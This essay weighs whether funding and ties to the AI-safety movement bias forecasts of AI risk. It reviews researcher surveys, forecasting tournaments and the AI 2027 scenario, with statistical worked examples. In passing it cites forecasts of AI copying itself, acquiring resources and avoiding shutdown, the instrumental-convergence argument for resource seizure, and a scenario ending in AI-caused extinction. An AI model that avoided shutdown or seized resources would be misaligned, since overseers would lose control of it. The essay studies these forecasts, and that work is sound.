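Each side had a defence. Soares used to be an engineer at Google and could easily earn more in industry. Yudkowsky had changed MIRI's mission twice, and a donor had once given him cryptocurrency partly so that he could afford to change his mind again. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, conceded that he stood to profit far more from his views than Yudkowsky did, but he had publicly doubted the case for AI risk since at least 2023, before he planned to start an AI company. Alexander offers the same defence for worried researchers,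 and it works about equally well for a sceptic.

Hardly anyone in this long argument discussed whether the essay was right, and even a complete victory for one side would have done little to settle that. If Barnett's shares fully explain his scepticism, then his scepticism is not evidence either way about whether AI is safe. The same is true of Yudkowsky's alarm if his salary fully explains it. Whatever anyone earns, readers can check Mechanize's central complaint by looking in the book for a prediction that could turn out false.

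Comparing interests still helps in deciding which claims to check most carefully. In the table below, "up" means an interest would push forecasts of AI risk higher, and "down" means it would push them lower.

| Group | Interest | Expected direction of bias |
|---|---|---|
| AI company founders and executives | Equity and freedom to build | Down, especially about their own products; up if the hype or capture theory is right |
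| AI company employees | Equity; for some, an earlier decision to work on safety | Down from equity; up from the earlier decision |
| Investors who fund Leading the Future | Fewer rules for the companies they own | Down |
| Founders of AI startups such as Mechanize | Equity that could make them extremely rich | Down |
| Professors with technology company funding | Future grants and access to systems | Down, or toward other subjects |
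| Staff of safety nonprofits such as MIRI | Salaries, donations and reputation | Up |
| Safety donors with AI shares | The value of the shares; a wish for past grants to have been worthwhile | Down about companies they own; up about AI in general |
| Evaluators such as METR and Redwood | Access and friendships at AI companies; support from safety donors | Down about companies that give access; up about AI in general |

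## Whether forecasters with movement ties give higher risk estimates

Leading figures in AI safety give much higher risk estimates than AI researchers in general. In February 2026 the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that organises much of the movement, held a summit for leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields. Fifty-nine of them let the organisers publish their estimates of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25% and the lowest answer was 5%. AI researchers in general gave a median of 5% when asked a similar question in 2023.

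It is harder to tell how much of this gap is due to movement ties, because surveys differ in their questions and in how they recruit respondents, and they rarely record who belongs to the movement.

### What AI researchers in general say

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. It collected the latest answers in 2024 and published them in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Alexander reports that over half of the respondents gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a comparably severe and permanent loss of human power, so the median must be at least 10%. He also reports that 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

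The apparent doubling since 2023 may not be real, because the 2023 results varied with the wording of the question. For that wave, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 authors and randomly gave each one of three versions of the extinction question. The simplest version asked about "future AI advances" causing the outcome, and the median answer was 5%. The median was also 5% for a version that added "within the next 100 years". The third version asked only about disasters that result from humans' inability to control AI systems, and the median was 10%.

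Losing control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so the third answer should be no higher than the first. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the wording evidently changed the median by a factor of two. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave an estimate of at least 10%. The 2024 figure of "over half" is close to the top of that range, and only comparing answers to identical questions could show whether researchers have become more worried.

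The choice of average also matters. The simplest version had a median of 5% but a mean of 16.2%, because a minority of respondents gave very high answers. Comparing one group's mean with another's median could therefore produce a gap of about 11 percentage points even if the two groups had identical distributions of answers.

The earlier waves were smaller, with 352 respondents in 2016 and 738 in 2022. The median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% in 2016, and at 5% or 10% in 2022, depending on the question. Open Philanthropy had only just made AI safety a priority in 2016, so its grants can hardly explain the AI researchers' median of 5% that year.

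### The dispute over the survey

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported complaints about the survey's framing and its links to effective altruism. Critics say the movement's interest in speculative futures draws attention away from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. Other academics object to asking for probabilities at all, because doing so assumes that people who build AI have special knowledge of the future. Grace and colleagues partly concede this, writing that their respondents are experts in AI research but may lack forecasting skill.

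The most common statistical complaint concerns who answered. AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers in 2023, and 15% took the survey. Commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), one reader suspected that many researchers who weren't worried about AI had never opened it. The large sample is no protection against this. Roughly half of the respondents gave 5% or more. If only 30% of the researchers who didn't respond would have done so, the share among everyone contacted would be

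$$0.15 \times 50\% + 0.85 \times 30\% = 33\%,$$

and the true median would be below 5%.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers that the invitation didn't mention risk. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and offered payment, so most people had no reason to expect questions about extinction. About 95% of those who answered anything reached the end, which suggests few gave up when the extinction questions appeared. Only 10.3% said they had a particular interest in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among respondents who had given the subject little or very little thought, the median risk estimate was still 5%.

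This last result is the best evidence against movement bias, because it leaves out nearly everyone who could count as an enthusiast. It is weaker evidence against the worry about dismissive researchers, because someone who thinks the subject is silly has probably also given it very little thought, and may have ignored the invitation for that reason. AI Impacts invited people who declined the 2024 survey to explain why, but just 12 did, which is far too few to settle anything. Two of them declined because they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research, such as long-term risks getting attention at the expense of "systemic problems".

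Some of the known distortions lower the survey's risk estimates rather than raise them. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates gave higher estimates of the risk but were underrepresented, responding at 84% of the usual rate. Women responded at about 66% of the usual rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad.

AI Impacts says money for this work has been easy to find, so it has little incentive to please funders. This won't reassure many critics, since the money may be easy to find because funders share the project's concerns. A better defence is that anyone can read the questions and run the survey again under another name. AI Impacts tried something like this in 2022, when it sent invitations with different combinations of logos, including Oxford University's and MIRI's. Response rates hardly changed, though Grace admits it was not a careful experiment.

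People may also say 5% when they mean something far smaller. In one experiment, people who first saw examples of unlikely events, such as dying from a lightning strike, and then answered in the form "1 in X" gave extinction estimates almost a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. AI Impacts replies that anyone who meant 0.0001% would have entered 0% or 1%. That is fair for people who have a definite tiny number in mind, but many people probably have no definite number until they are asked for one. If so, the absolute level of their estimates means little, but a comparison between two groups can still be informative if both answered the same question in the same format.

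### People who work on AI risk

*Existential risk from AI survey results* reports a 2021 survey by Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI. He sent it to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 answered. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30% and the mean 40%. When he asked about the same loss happening because humanity had done too little technical safety research, the median was 20% and the mean 30%.

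These numbers are far higher than AI Impacts' 5%, but Bensinger's questions cover much more than extinction. If people lived long, comfortable lives on Earth but badly designed AI kept them from ever settling the rest of the galaxy, a longtermist might well call that future drastically less valuable than it could have been. As one commenter pointed out, people who think small early choices have huge effects on the long-run future will give high answers, so they could tell Bensinger 30% and AI Impacts 5% without contradicting themselves.

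The same commenter found that three earlier surveys had also been anonymous, and all three got notably lower answers than Bensinger's did. So people's greater willingness to admit to alarming estimates anonymously doesn't explain the gap.

The 2026 summit allows a better comparison because its question was worded similarly to AI Impacts' question. The mean answer was 34%, about twice the researchers' mean of 16.2%, and half of the answers fell between 14% and 50%. But the summit took place more than two years after the 2023 survey, and AI improved greatly in between. If the 2024 median of at least 10% is the better baseline, the gap between medians is at most 15 percentage points instead of 20.

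The summit's respondents were also an unusual group even within AI safety. One critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas and recommended memos by prominent advocates of those ideas, then polled the guests and presented the results as the view of the field's leaders. An organiser accepted that the guests leaned one way but thought many had answered before reading the memos.

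People without a career in AI safety can also give high estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean estimate of 50.5% among the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk, surveyed before the event began. This was well above the mean at the summit. The question asked them to suppose that AI development went "unimpeded", which probably raised their answers, but the main reason for the high mean may be that worried people go to events about AI risk.

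In a survey published in 2025, Severin Field tried to explain why some AI experts, like Roman Yampolskiy, put the chance of catastrophe at 99% while others, like Yann LeCun, put it near zero. The 111 experts surveyed fell into two clusters, those who saw AI as a controllable tool and those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent. While 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", Bostrom's argument that almost any goal gives an AI system a reason to seize resources. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas.

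"Instrumental convergence" is a term from the movement's own literature, so testing whether someone knows it partly tests their contact with the movement. People who were already worried are more likely to have read that literature, so the unconcerned experts would not necessarily worry more if they knew more. Field's result is also in some tension with AI Impacts' finding that researchers who had thought little about the subject gave the same median as everyone else. The results may differ because Field measured knowledge of particular arguments, while AI Impacts asked people how much they had thought about the issue.

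People who work for AI companies also seem to make bolder forecasts. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers at leading companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical that it would lead to explosive growth. Company researchers might expect faster growth because they see unreleased models, because they own shares, or because people who already expect it apply for those jobs. An interviewer can't distinguish these reasons by asking what someone believes.

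### Superforecasters against specialists

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and the rest mostly experts on AI, nuclear war, biology or climate. Participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and read other teams' arguments. The institute paid prizes for good forecasts and persuasive explanations.

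Outcomes in 2100 won't be known in time to award prizes, so for distant questions the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for correctly predicting what other forecasters will say. This gives people a reason to take the other side's thinking seriously, but it can't reward them for being right about AI. The table gives the median final forecasts of the 88 superforecasters and roughly 30 AI experts who answered.

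| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humans within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI reduces the human population below 5,000 | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' extinction estimate was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030 but only about eight times theirs for 2100. So much of the disagreement was about how soon AI could become that dangerous. Forecasters within the groups also disagreed widely. Even without the most extreme tenth of answers, estimates of extinction by 2100 ranged from less than one in a million to 37%.

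The tournament is one of the few studies that recorded contact with the movement. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Contact may therefore explain the gap, but these percentages alone can't confirm it. The 42% figure covers experts on every subject, but suppose it also holds for the AI experts. At least half of the AI experts put extinction at 3% or more. Even if that half included everyone who had attended a meetup, it would also have to include at least another 8% of the AI experts, or about one in seven of those who had never attended one. Some AI experts without this contact would then have given high estimates, though the typical one could still have agreed with the superforecasters.

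Two other features of the tournament could have raised the experts' risk estimates. The institute struggled to recruit experts, and those willing to spend months discussing human extinction may be unusually open to strange ideas. Participants also received a list of seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were exactly 5%. One critic suspects the experts were afraid to stray far from that number. But the superforecasters saw the same list, so it can explain the gap between the two groups only if it influenced the superforecasters less.

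Months of argument changed very few minds in either group, even though participants could win money by being persuasive. Neither group was clearly more accurate on the short-range questions that have since resolved.

### The adversarial collaboration

The institute then tried to find out why the two sides disagreed. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a study it ran in April and May 2023 and published in 2024. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together and agree in advance on the test. Eleven participants were specialists worried about AI, and eleven were sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The institute chose them because they disagreed, so the size of their disagreement is weak evidence of how much insiders and outsiders usually differ.

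At the start, the worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 25%, and the sceptics' was 0.10%. After both groups had studied and debated each other's arguments, the medians were 20% and 0.12%.

The sceptics heard the arguments from people who knew them well and barely changed their estimates. This is evidence against the view that outsiders give low estimates because they haven't heard the arguments, though the sceptics may have lacked the technical background to judge them or may have been stubborn. It is equally evidence against the view that the worried specialists had simply never heard a good objection.

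Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers should change someone's mind. One of the best they found was whether METR or a similar group would conclude before 2030 that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, in expectation, narrow the 20-percentage-point gap by about one point.

An invented example shows how such a calculation can work. A worried forecaster puts the risk at 20% and gives AI an even chance of passing the test. The forecaster would move to 22% if AI passed and 18% if it failed. A sceptic puts the risk at 0.1%, gives AI a 10% chance of passing, and would move to 1% if it passed and roughly zero if it failed. The gap is now 19.9 points. It would grow to 21 if AI passed and shrink to 18 if it failed. The two forecasters therefore expect average gaps of

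$$0.5 \times 21 + 0.5 \times 18 = 19.5 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.1 \times 21 + 0.9 \times 18 = 18.3.$$

The midpoint is 18.9, one point less than today's gap. Both forecasters in this example are willing to change their minds, but neither thinks one test is much evidence about a catastrophe decades later. If that is true of the real participants, events before 2030 may do little to show which side was biased.

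The groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer period. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause a major fall in population, very low well-being or extinction within the next thousand years. These outcomes are broader than an existential catastrophe, but the sceptics didn't think that AI was harmless. A critic might answer that campaigners need the danger to seem near, so pressure to exaggerate would affect forecasts for this century rather than this millennium, and the collaboration's results can't rule that out.

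### A broader panel

The institute's newer project draws on a wider range of experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced a panel of 339 people from industry, academia and policy who make monthly forecasts. The institute also puts the questions to superforecasters and members of the public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026 it asked them about disasters caused by AI and published the results in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

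The usual order reversed for a smaller disaster, one that kills at least 50 people or costs $100 billion by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, the median expert 62% and the public 35%. Superforecasters' low estimates of extinction therefore don't come from general optimism about AI. The public's answer is odd because 63% of Americans told Politico's pollsters a few months later that AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Extinction would also count as a disaster that kills at least 50 people, so many of those polled must consider a risk well below 50% "moderate".

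The panel also estimated the chance that an AI catastrophe kills more than 10% of people within five years, the same threshold as in the tournament. The median expert put this at 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and 10% if it is rapid, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. The tournament's AI experts had given 12% without assuming rapid progress. This suggests that they were more worried than experts in general, perhaps because the movement was so well represented among them. The comparison is rough, though, because the two studies took place four years apart and asked the question in different ways.

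These conditional forecasts also show how two people can agree about the danger and still give different estimates. Suppose both accept the panel's 2% and 10%, and both think that progress must be either slow or rapid. One puts the chance of rapid progress at 80%, the other at 20%. Their estimates of the risk are

$$0.8 \times 10\% + 0.2 \times 2\% = 8.4\% \quad\text{and}\quad 0.2 \times 10\% + 0.8 \times 2\% = 3.6\%.$$

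Two forecasters can give different risk estimates solely because they forecast different AI capabilities. A reader who saw only the final numbers might accuse the one with the higher estimate of exaggerating the danger. Surveys with separate questions about capabilities and danger are much more useful for finding bias.

Panels like this can still mislead. One early question asked panellists to predict what other people would judge to have happened, but the report presented their answers as ordinary probabilities. Readers of *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the project, noticed the error, and the institute corrected the report.

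### The missing study

People who have contact with the movement tend to give higher risk estimates. But all the surveys that compare groups do so at a single point in time, so we can't tell from them whether the movement raises people's estimates or attracts people whose estimates are already high. Differences in knowledge of the subject could also explain part of the gap, although the sceptics who studied it for the adversarial collaboration hardly changed their minds.

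People may also start from different priors, the probabilities they would give before looking at the evidence. Suppose two people agree that the evidence is ten times as probable if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. One starts at 0.1% and the other at 3%. Multiplying the odds by ten brings the first to about 1% and the second to about 24%. They interpret the evidence in the same way but end up about 23 percentage points apart. Someone who thinks that new technologies usually turn out fine and someone who thinks that new and smarter species usually displace old ones could easily start this far apart without any influence from a funder.

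To separate these explanations, researchers would have to question the same people before and after they join the movement or receive its money. The Harvard study did ask the same people twice, but attending one event is a much weaker tie than a job or a grant. The study would also need a comparison group, because news about AI can change everyone's estimates. If $F$ is the average estimate of people who get funding and $U$ the average of similar people who don't, the effect of the funding is

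$$(F_{\text{after}} - F_{\text{before}}) - (U_{\text{after}} - U_{\text{before}}).$$

If funded people's estimates rise from 10% to 16% and the others' rise from 10% to 13%, the effect of funding is three percentage points, because the other three would have happened anyway. Researchers could also check for selection by comparing the estimates from before the funding with those of AI researchers who never applied.

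A training programme such as BlueDot Impact or MATS would be well placed to test whether movement ties raise risk estimates if it had more suitable applicants than places. It could allocate some places by lottery, so that the applicants admitted and those turned away would differ only by chance. Applicants should give their estimates privately to someone with no say in admissions, because otherwise they may write what they think the selectors want to hear. The researchers would also have to keep surveying people who leave the field, because losing doubters from the sample would raise the average estimate even if nobody had changed their mind.

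The study wouldn't have to be very large. As a rule of thumb, each group needs about $16\sigma^2/\delta^2$ people for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size $\delta$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the changes in their estimates. If the standard deviation is 15 percentage points and the effect is five points, each group needs 144 people. For comparison, BlueDot has trained more than 4,500 people.

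Existing panels could provide weaker evidence sooner. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question about AI's effect on society that it first asked in summer 2025. If it also asked panellists each year about their jobs, grants and friends in the movement, it could see whether their estimates rise after they form new ties or were already high beforehand.

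Even a clear rise in risk estimates after joining wouldn't prove bias, because people might have learned something true. To help separate these explanations, researchers could add a third group of unsuccessful applicants, paid to study the same material for the same number of hours but without the job, the colleagues or the prospect of another grant. If their estimates rose as much as the funded group's, the arguments would be the more likely cause. If only the funded group's estimates rose, money, friendship or status probably contributed.

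## Whether past forecasts erred toward alarm

Forecasts whose dates have passed can help show whether the higher estimates from people with movement ties are wrong. If the ties inflate forecasts, people with those ties should usually have expected AI to advance faster, or do more harm, than it did.

### Why the direction of an error matters

Signed error is the forecast minus the outcome. If AI scores 70% on a test, someone who predicted 80% has an error of +10 percentage points, and someone who predicted 60% has an error of −10. One error is weak evidence of bias, but a forecaster whose errors average well above zero across many unrelated questions is probably biased.

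Ordinary accuracy scores hide this because they discard the sign. The most common one for probabilities, the Brier score, averages the squared errors, so a lower score is better. Suppose ten disasters could each happen in a certain year, and five of them do. An alarmist had given each an 80% chance and an optimist had given each 20%. If a disaster that happens counts as 1 and one that doesn't counts as 0, their Brier scores are

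$$\frac{5(0.8-1)^2+5(0.8-0)^2}{10}=0.34 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{5(0.2-1)^2+5(0.2-0)^2}{10}=0.34.$$

The scores are identical, yet the alarmist's errors average +30 percentage points and the optimist's −30.

For forecasts of dates, a negative error means the forecast was too alarming. A forecast of 2027 for something that happens in 2030 has an error of −3 years. Single probabilities are also easy to misread. Even if 20% is exactly the right probability for an event, a forecast of 20% will have an error of +20 points whenever the event doesn't happen, which is four times in five.

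### The tournament's AI questions

The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament on existential risk collected forecasts from superforecasters and specialists in 2022. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises the answers known by 2025, which covered 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four of those questions concerned tests of AI. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the result AI later achieved.

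| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters did so by more. The experts were much more likely to have attended an effective altruism meetup. If contact with the movement inflated the experts' forecasts, those forecasts were still too low.

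All four results probably reflect one surprise, how fast language models improved, so they are weaker evidence than four independent results would be. Specialists may also expect rapid progress in the technologies they know best, which could explain the experts' lead over the superforecasters on AI. Such optimism was right for AI but wrong for carbon capture. In 2024, direct air capture removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the atmosphere, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median domain expert 0.60 million.

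Superforecasters and experts working in their own fields had nearly identical accuracy scores across all 38 questions. Those scores alone don't show that both groups predicted slower AI progress than occurred.

### Later forecasts

Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI since the tournament. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of software task, in hours of expert human work, that it completes at a given success rate. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long the horizon for 80% success would be at the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours. The superforecasters no longer expect slower progress than the experts do. Their median date for artificial general intelligence, if it arrives this century, is 2047,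 three years before the experts' median.

The largest errors were in forecasts about mathematics. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that over 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, and OpenAI had announced a solution to a Millennium Prize problem. The expert panel that Murphy and colleagues introduced in 2025 came closer, giving a median probability of 60% that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040.

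Todd co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, so he has strong ties to effective altruism. When he argued in March 2025 that artificial general intelligence might arrive by 2030, critics accused him of believing company hype. But in most of the forecasts he reviewed, he had predicted slower progress than occurred. For example, he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. He chose which forecasts to review, and a critic might have chosen others, but he would have had little reason to pick ones that embarrassed him.

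Older checks gave more mixed results. Open Philanthropy analyzed a forecasting tournament with cash prizes and found that forecasters had underestimated progress on AI benchmarks (standard tests of what AI can do), though not on every other measure. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back at 32 milestones that 352 AI researchers had forecast in 2016 and judged the overall timing of the forecasts "just right".

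The best evidence of exaggeration comes from predictions by famous individuals. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September, and four had failed because they expected too much too soon. Geoffrey Hinton had expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021. Dario Amodei had expected it to write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk had expected it to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had expected AI agents to join the workforce that year.

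The ledger selects for the most publicized predictions, which are likely to be unusually bold, and five is a very small sample. But Todd also found that company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and suggests that when they predict something within six months, readers should expect it in six to 18 months. Three of the four men whose predictions failed run AI companies, which raise money more easily if investors expect rapid progress. Hinton made his forecast years before he began warning about extinction. Commercial interest seems to explain these failures better than movement ties do, although Amodei's error also counts against the movement if Anthropic is part of it.

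### How worried forecasters did in 2025

A more direct test would score forecasts by people already worried about AI. Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, asked 421 people to predict AI progress over the coming year. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes them as fairly typical of the AI safety community. Subtracting each outcome from the group's median forecast shows how far that forecast was too high or too low.

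| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | −0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% | +7.1 points |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% | −20 points |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | −12.6 points |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | −0.7 points |
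| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | −$14.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.625% | +1.4 points |

Five of the seven errors are negative, so these worried forecasters underestimated AI more often than they overestimated it. They did overestimate how much the public would worry, a natural mistake for people who are worried themselves.

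The survey also asked about OpenAI's ratings of its models' ability to cause several kinds of serious harm. Respondents estimated the chance that each rating would rise during 2025, giving 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If those probabilities were right, about 1.6 of the three ratings would have risen on average, but all three rose. Many respondents had doubted that AI would give much help to a novice trying to make a weapon.

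These ratings reflect what OpenAI believes its models could do, not actual harm, and three cases are too few to establish a bias. Still, a community that habitually exaggerated danger would probably have predicted more increases than occurred.

Epoch AI wrote the analysis with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, so the people checking the forecasts come from much the same community as the people who made them. However, the outcomes are public, and the analysis includes errors in both directions. Ajeya Cotra, who placed third, reported in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence being somewhat too bullish about benchmarks and "much too bearish" about revenue. After joining METR, Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that forecasts made in January for software engineering already looked much too conservative, ten months before they were due.

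### AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a harder test because it is among the most alarming forecasts from people with movement ties. Its lead author was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. Thomas Larsen had founded a group that lobbied for AI regulation, and Eli Lifland had co-founded AI Digest. The fifth author, Romeo Dean, worked on the computing and security forecasts.

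In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI takes over coding in early 2027 and improves itself, far surpassing people at every intellectual task by the end of that year. In one of the two endings, it kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon in 2030. Lifland explained the choice of 2027 in an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. That year was roughly Kokotajlo's median date when the team started writing in early 2024. His median had moved later by the time they published, but rewriting the story around 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work, and the whole team still thought 2027 was the most likely year or close to it.

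The title used the most likely year, which was earlier than the median, and many readers won't notice the difference. This made the published story more alarming than its authors' median estimates, even if they chose the earlier date mostly for convenience.

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's 2025 predictions in February 2026. Progress at 65% of the predicted pace stretches the 21 months from April 2025 to January 2027 into

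$$21 / 0.65 \approx 32 \text{ months},$$

so events that the scenario placed in January 2027 would happen around December 2027. The corrected figure of 75% would bring them forward to August. The scenario had expected AI to score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the best model got 74.5%. It was also too early about how much AI would speed up software research. But OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. By September 2026, according to Todd, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year, when the scenario had given the leading company $38 billion.

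The scenario predicted faster progress than occurred on most of these measures, so it erred toward alarm, but by months rather than decades. The researchers who expected AI to take until 2054 to solve a major mathematical problem made a far larger error in the other direction. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work, and Todd's estimate that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace comes from the same team, so it isn't an independent check.

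The team has since changed its dates several times. *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, December 2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the original model had. Three months later, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for a similar milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because time horizons were doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made the dates slightly earlier again in August.

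The November update forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. In it, Lifland and colleagues took METR's new figures to mean that AI was making AI progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance. They extended recent trends in several simple ways, most of which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. They warned that they had written the post quickly and might have made modelling errors.

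The team postponed its dates in December 2025, later moved them closer again, and explained each change. Critics sometimes compare forecasters like these to preachers who keep postponing the end of the world, but a group that cared only about raising the alarm would have had little reason to publish the December model. Frequent revision does make a team harder to score, because supporters can point to whichever forecast came closest. A fair score would use the team's forecast dates as they stood at fixed times, such as every January.

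### Two ways of criticising the scenario

A computational physicist who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum examined *AI 2027*'s timeline model and its code. The critic first noticed that in roughly 40% of the model's weighting, each doubling of AI's time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, then $n$ doublings take

$$4.5 \times \frac{1-0.9^n}{1-0.9} = 45\,(1-0.9^n) \text{ months}.$$

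This is always less than 45 months, however large $n$ is, so the model predicts that AI will be able to do tasks of unlimited length in under four years. The starting time horizon has little effect on the most likely arrival date for superhuman coders. When one reader set it to 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the model's most likely arrival date was still 2026, although the median moved to 2035. That change adds 36 doublings, which would have taken more than 13 years at a fixed doubling time of 4.5 months.

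The critic also pointed out that the modellers had treated the 10% as certain, although it strongly affected the result. One of the modellers' arguments for accelerating growth, about the shrinking delay before companies release new models, supported slower growth. Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before it was published, agreed to remove that argument, and allowed the 10% to vary in a new version of the model. He still defended the general approach, because he thinks nobody can forecast this subject only by extending trends.

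The team also admitted that a graph it had shared did not show a real run of the model. Measured time horizons later grew at 0.66 times the pace shown on that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace of a correct central run, so the graph was more alarming than the model itself.

These faults mostly made superhuman AI seem closer, which is what motivated reasoning would produce. But the critic was looking for reasons to doubt an early date and might not have noticed errors that pushed the date too late. Lifland himself raised the possibility of motivated reasoning. He had hesitated to add a prominent warning that the model depended on intuitive guesses, partly because he feared that people outside the rationalist community would then dismiss it. He acknowledged that this might be a rationalisation of what he had already done.

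Another critic argued that the scenario works as propaganda for OpenAI, because a company much like OpenAI wins the race and the scenario resolves almost every uncertainty in the way that would make OpenAI most valuable. The critic thought Kokotajlo's years at OpenAI had shaped what he found plausible, but did not think that he was lying or that OpenAI had paid for the scenario.

A researcher who knew Kokotajlo pointed out in reply that most of the authors had never worked for OpenAI or a competitor. Kokotajlo had held broadly similar views before he joined OpenAI, and had later risked his equity to stay free to criticise the company. As far as this researcher knew, the project had received no money from Open Philanthropy. The critic answered that general views about AI are different from the scenario's very specific story, which Kokotajlo could still have absorbed at OpenAI.

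Neither side could settle this, because nobody can observe what Kokotajlo would have written without his time at OpenAI. The discussion became more useful when the critic doubted that coding assistants would speed up research by 50% by the date given in the scenario, an objection that didn't depend on who wrote it. The February grading supported that doubt because the speed-up was behind schedule, but METR's November estimate suggested that AI had since caught up.

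The physicist found specific errors in the model that the authors could correct. Kokotajlo's career might have given someone a reason to look for errors, but arguing from it revealed none. The errors didn't prove the forecast wrong, and events in 2026 moved faster than the improved model had predicted.

### Failed predictions of harm

Among well-known examples, forecasts of harm have a worse record than forecasts of capability. In 1999 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then about 20, wrongly predicted that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and would probably destroy humanity. He had no career in AI safety to protect at the time, so his error is stronger evidence of poor judgement than of bias from the movement's money.

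In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released the model nine months later, after finding no strong evidence that anyone had misused the smaller versions. Hinton's forecast about radiologists was also a prediction of harm, since a whole profession would have lost its work. Todd notes that most forecasters, including himself, correctly expected little effect on employment so far.

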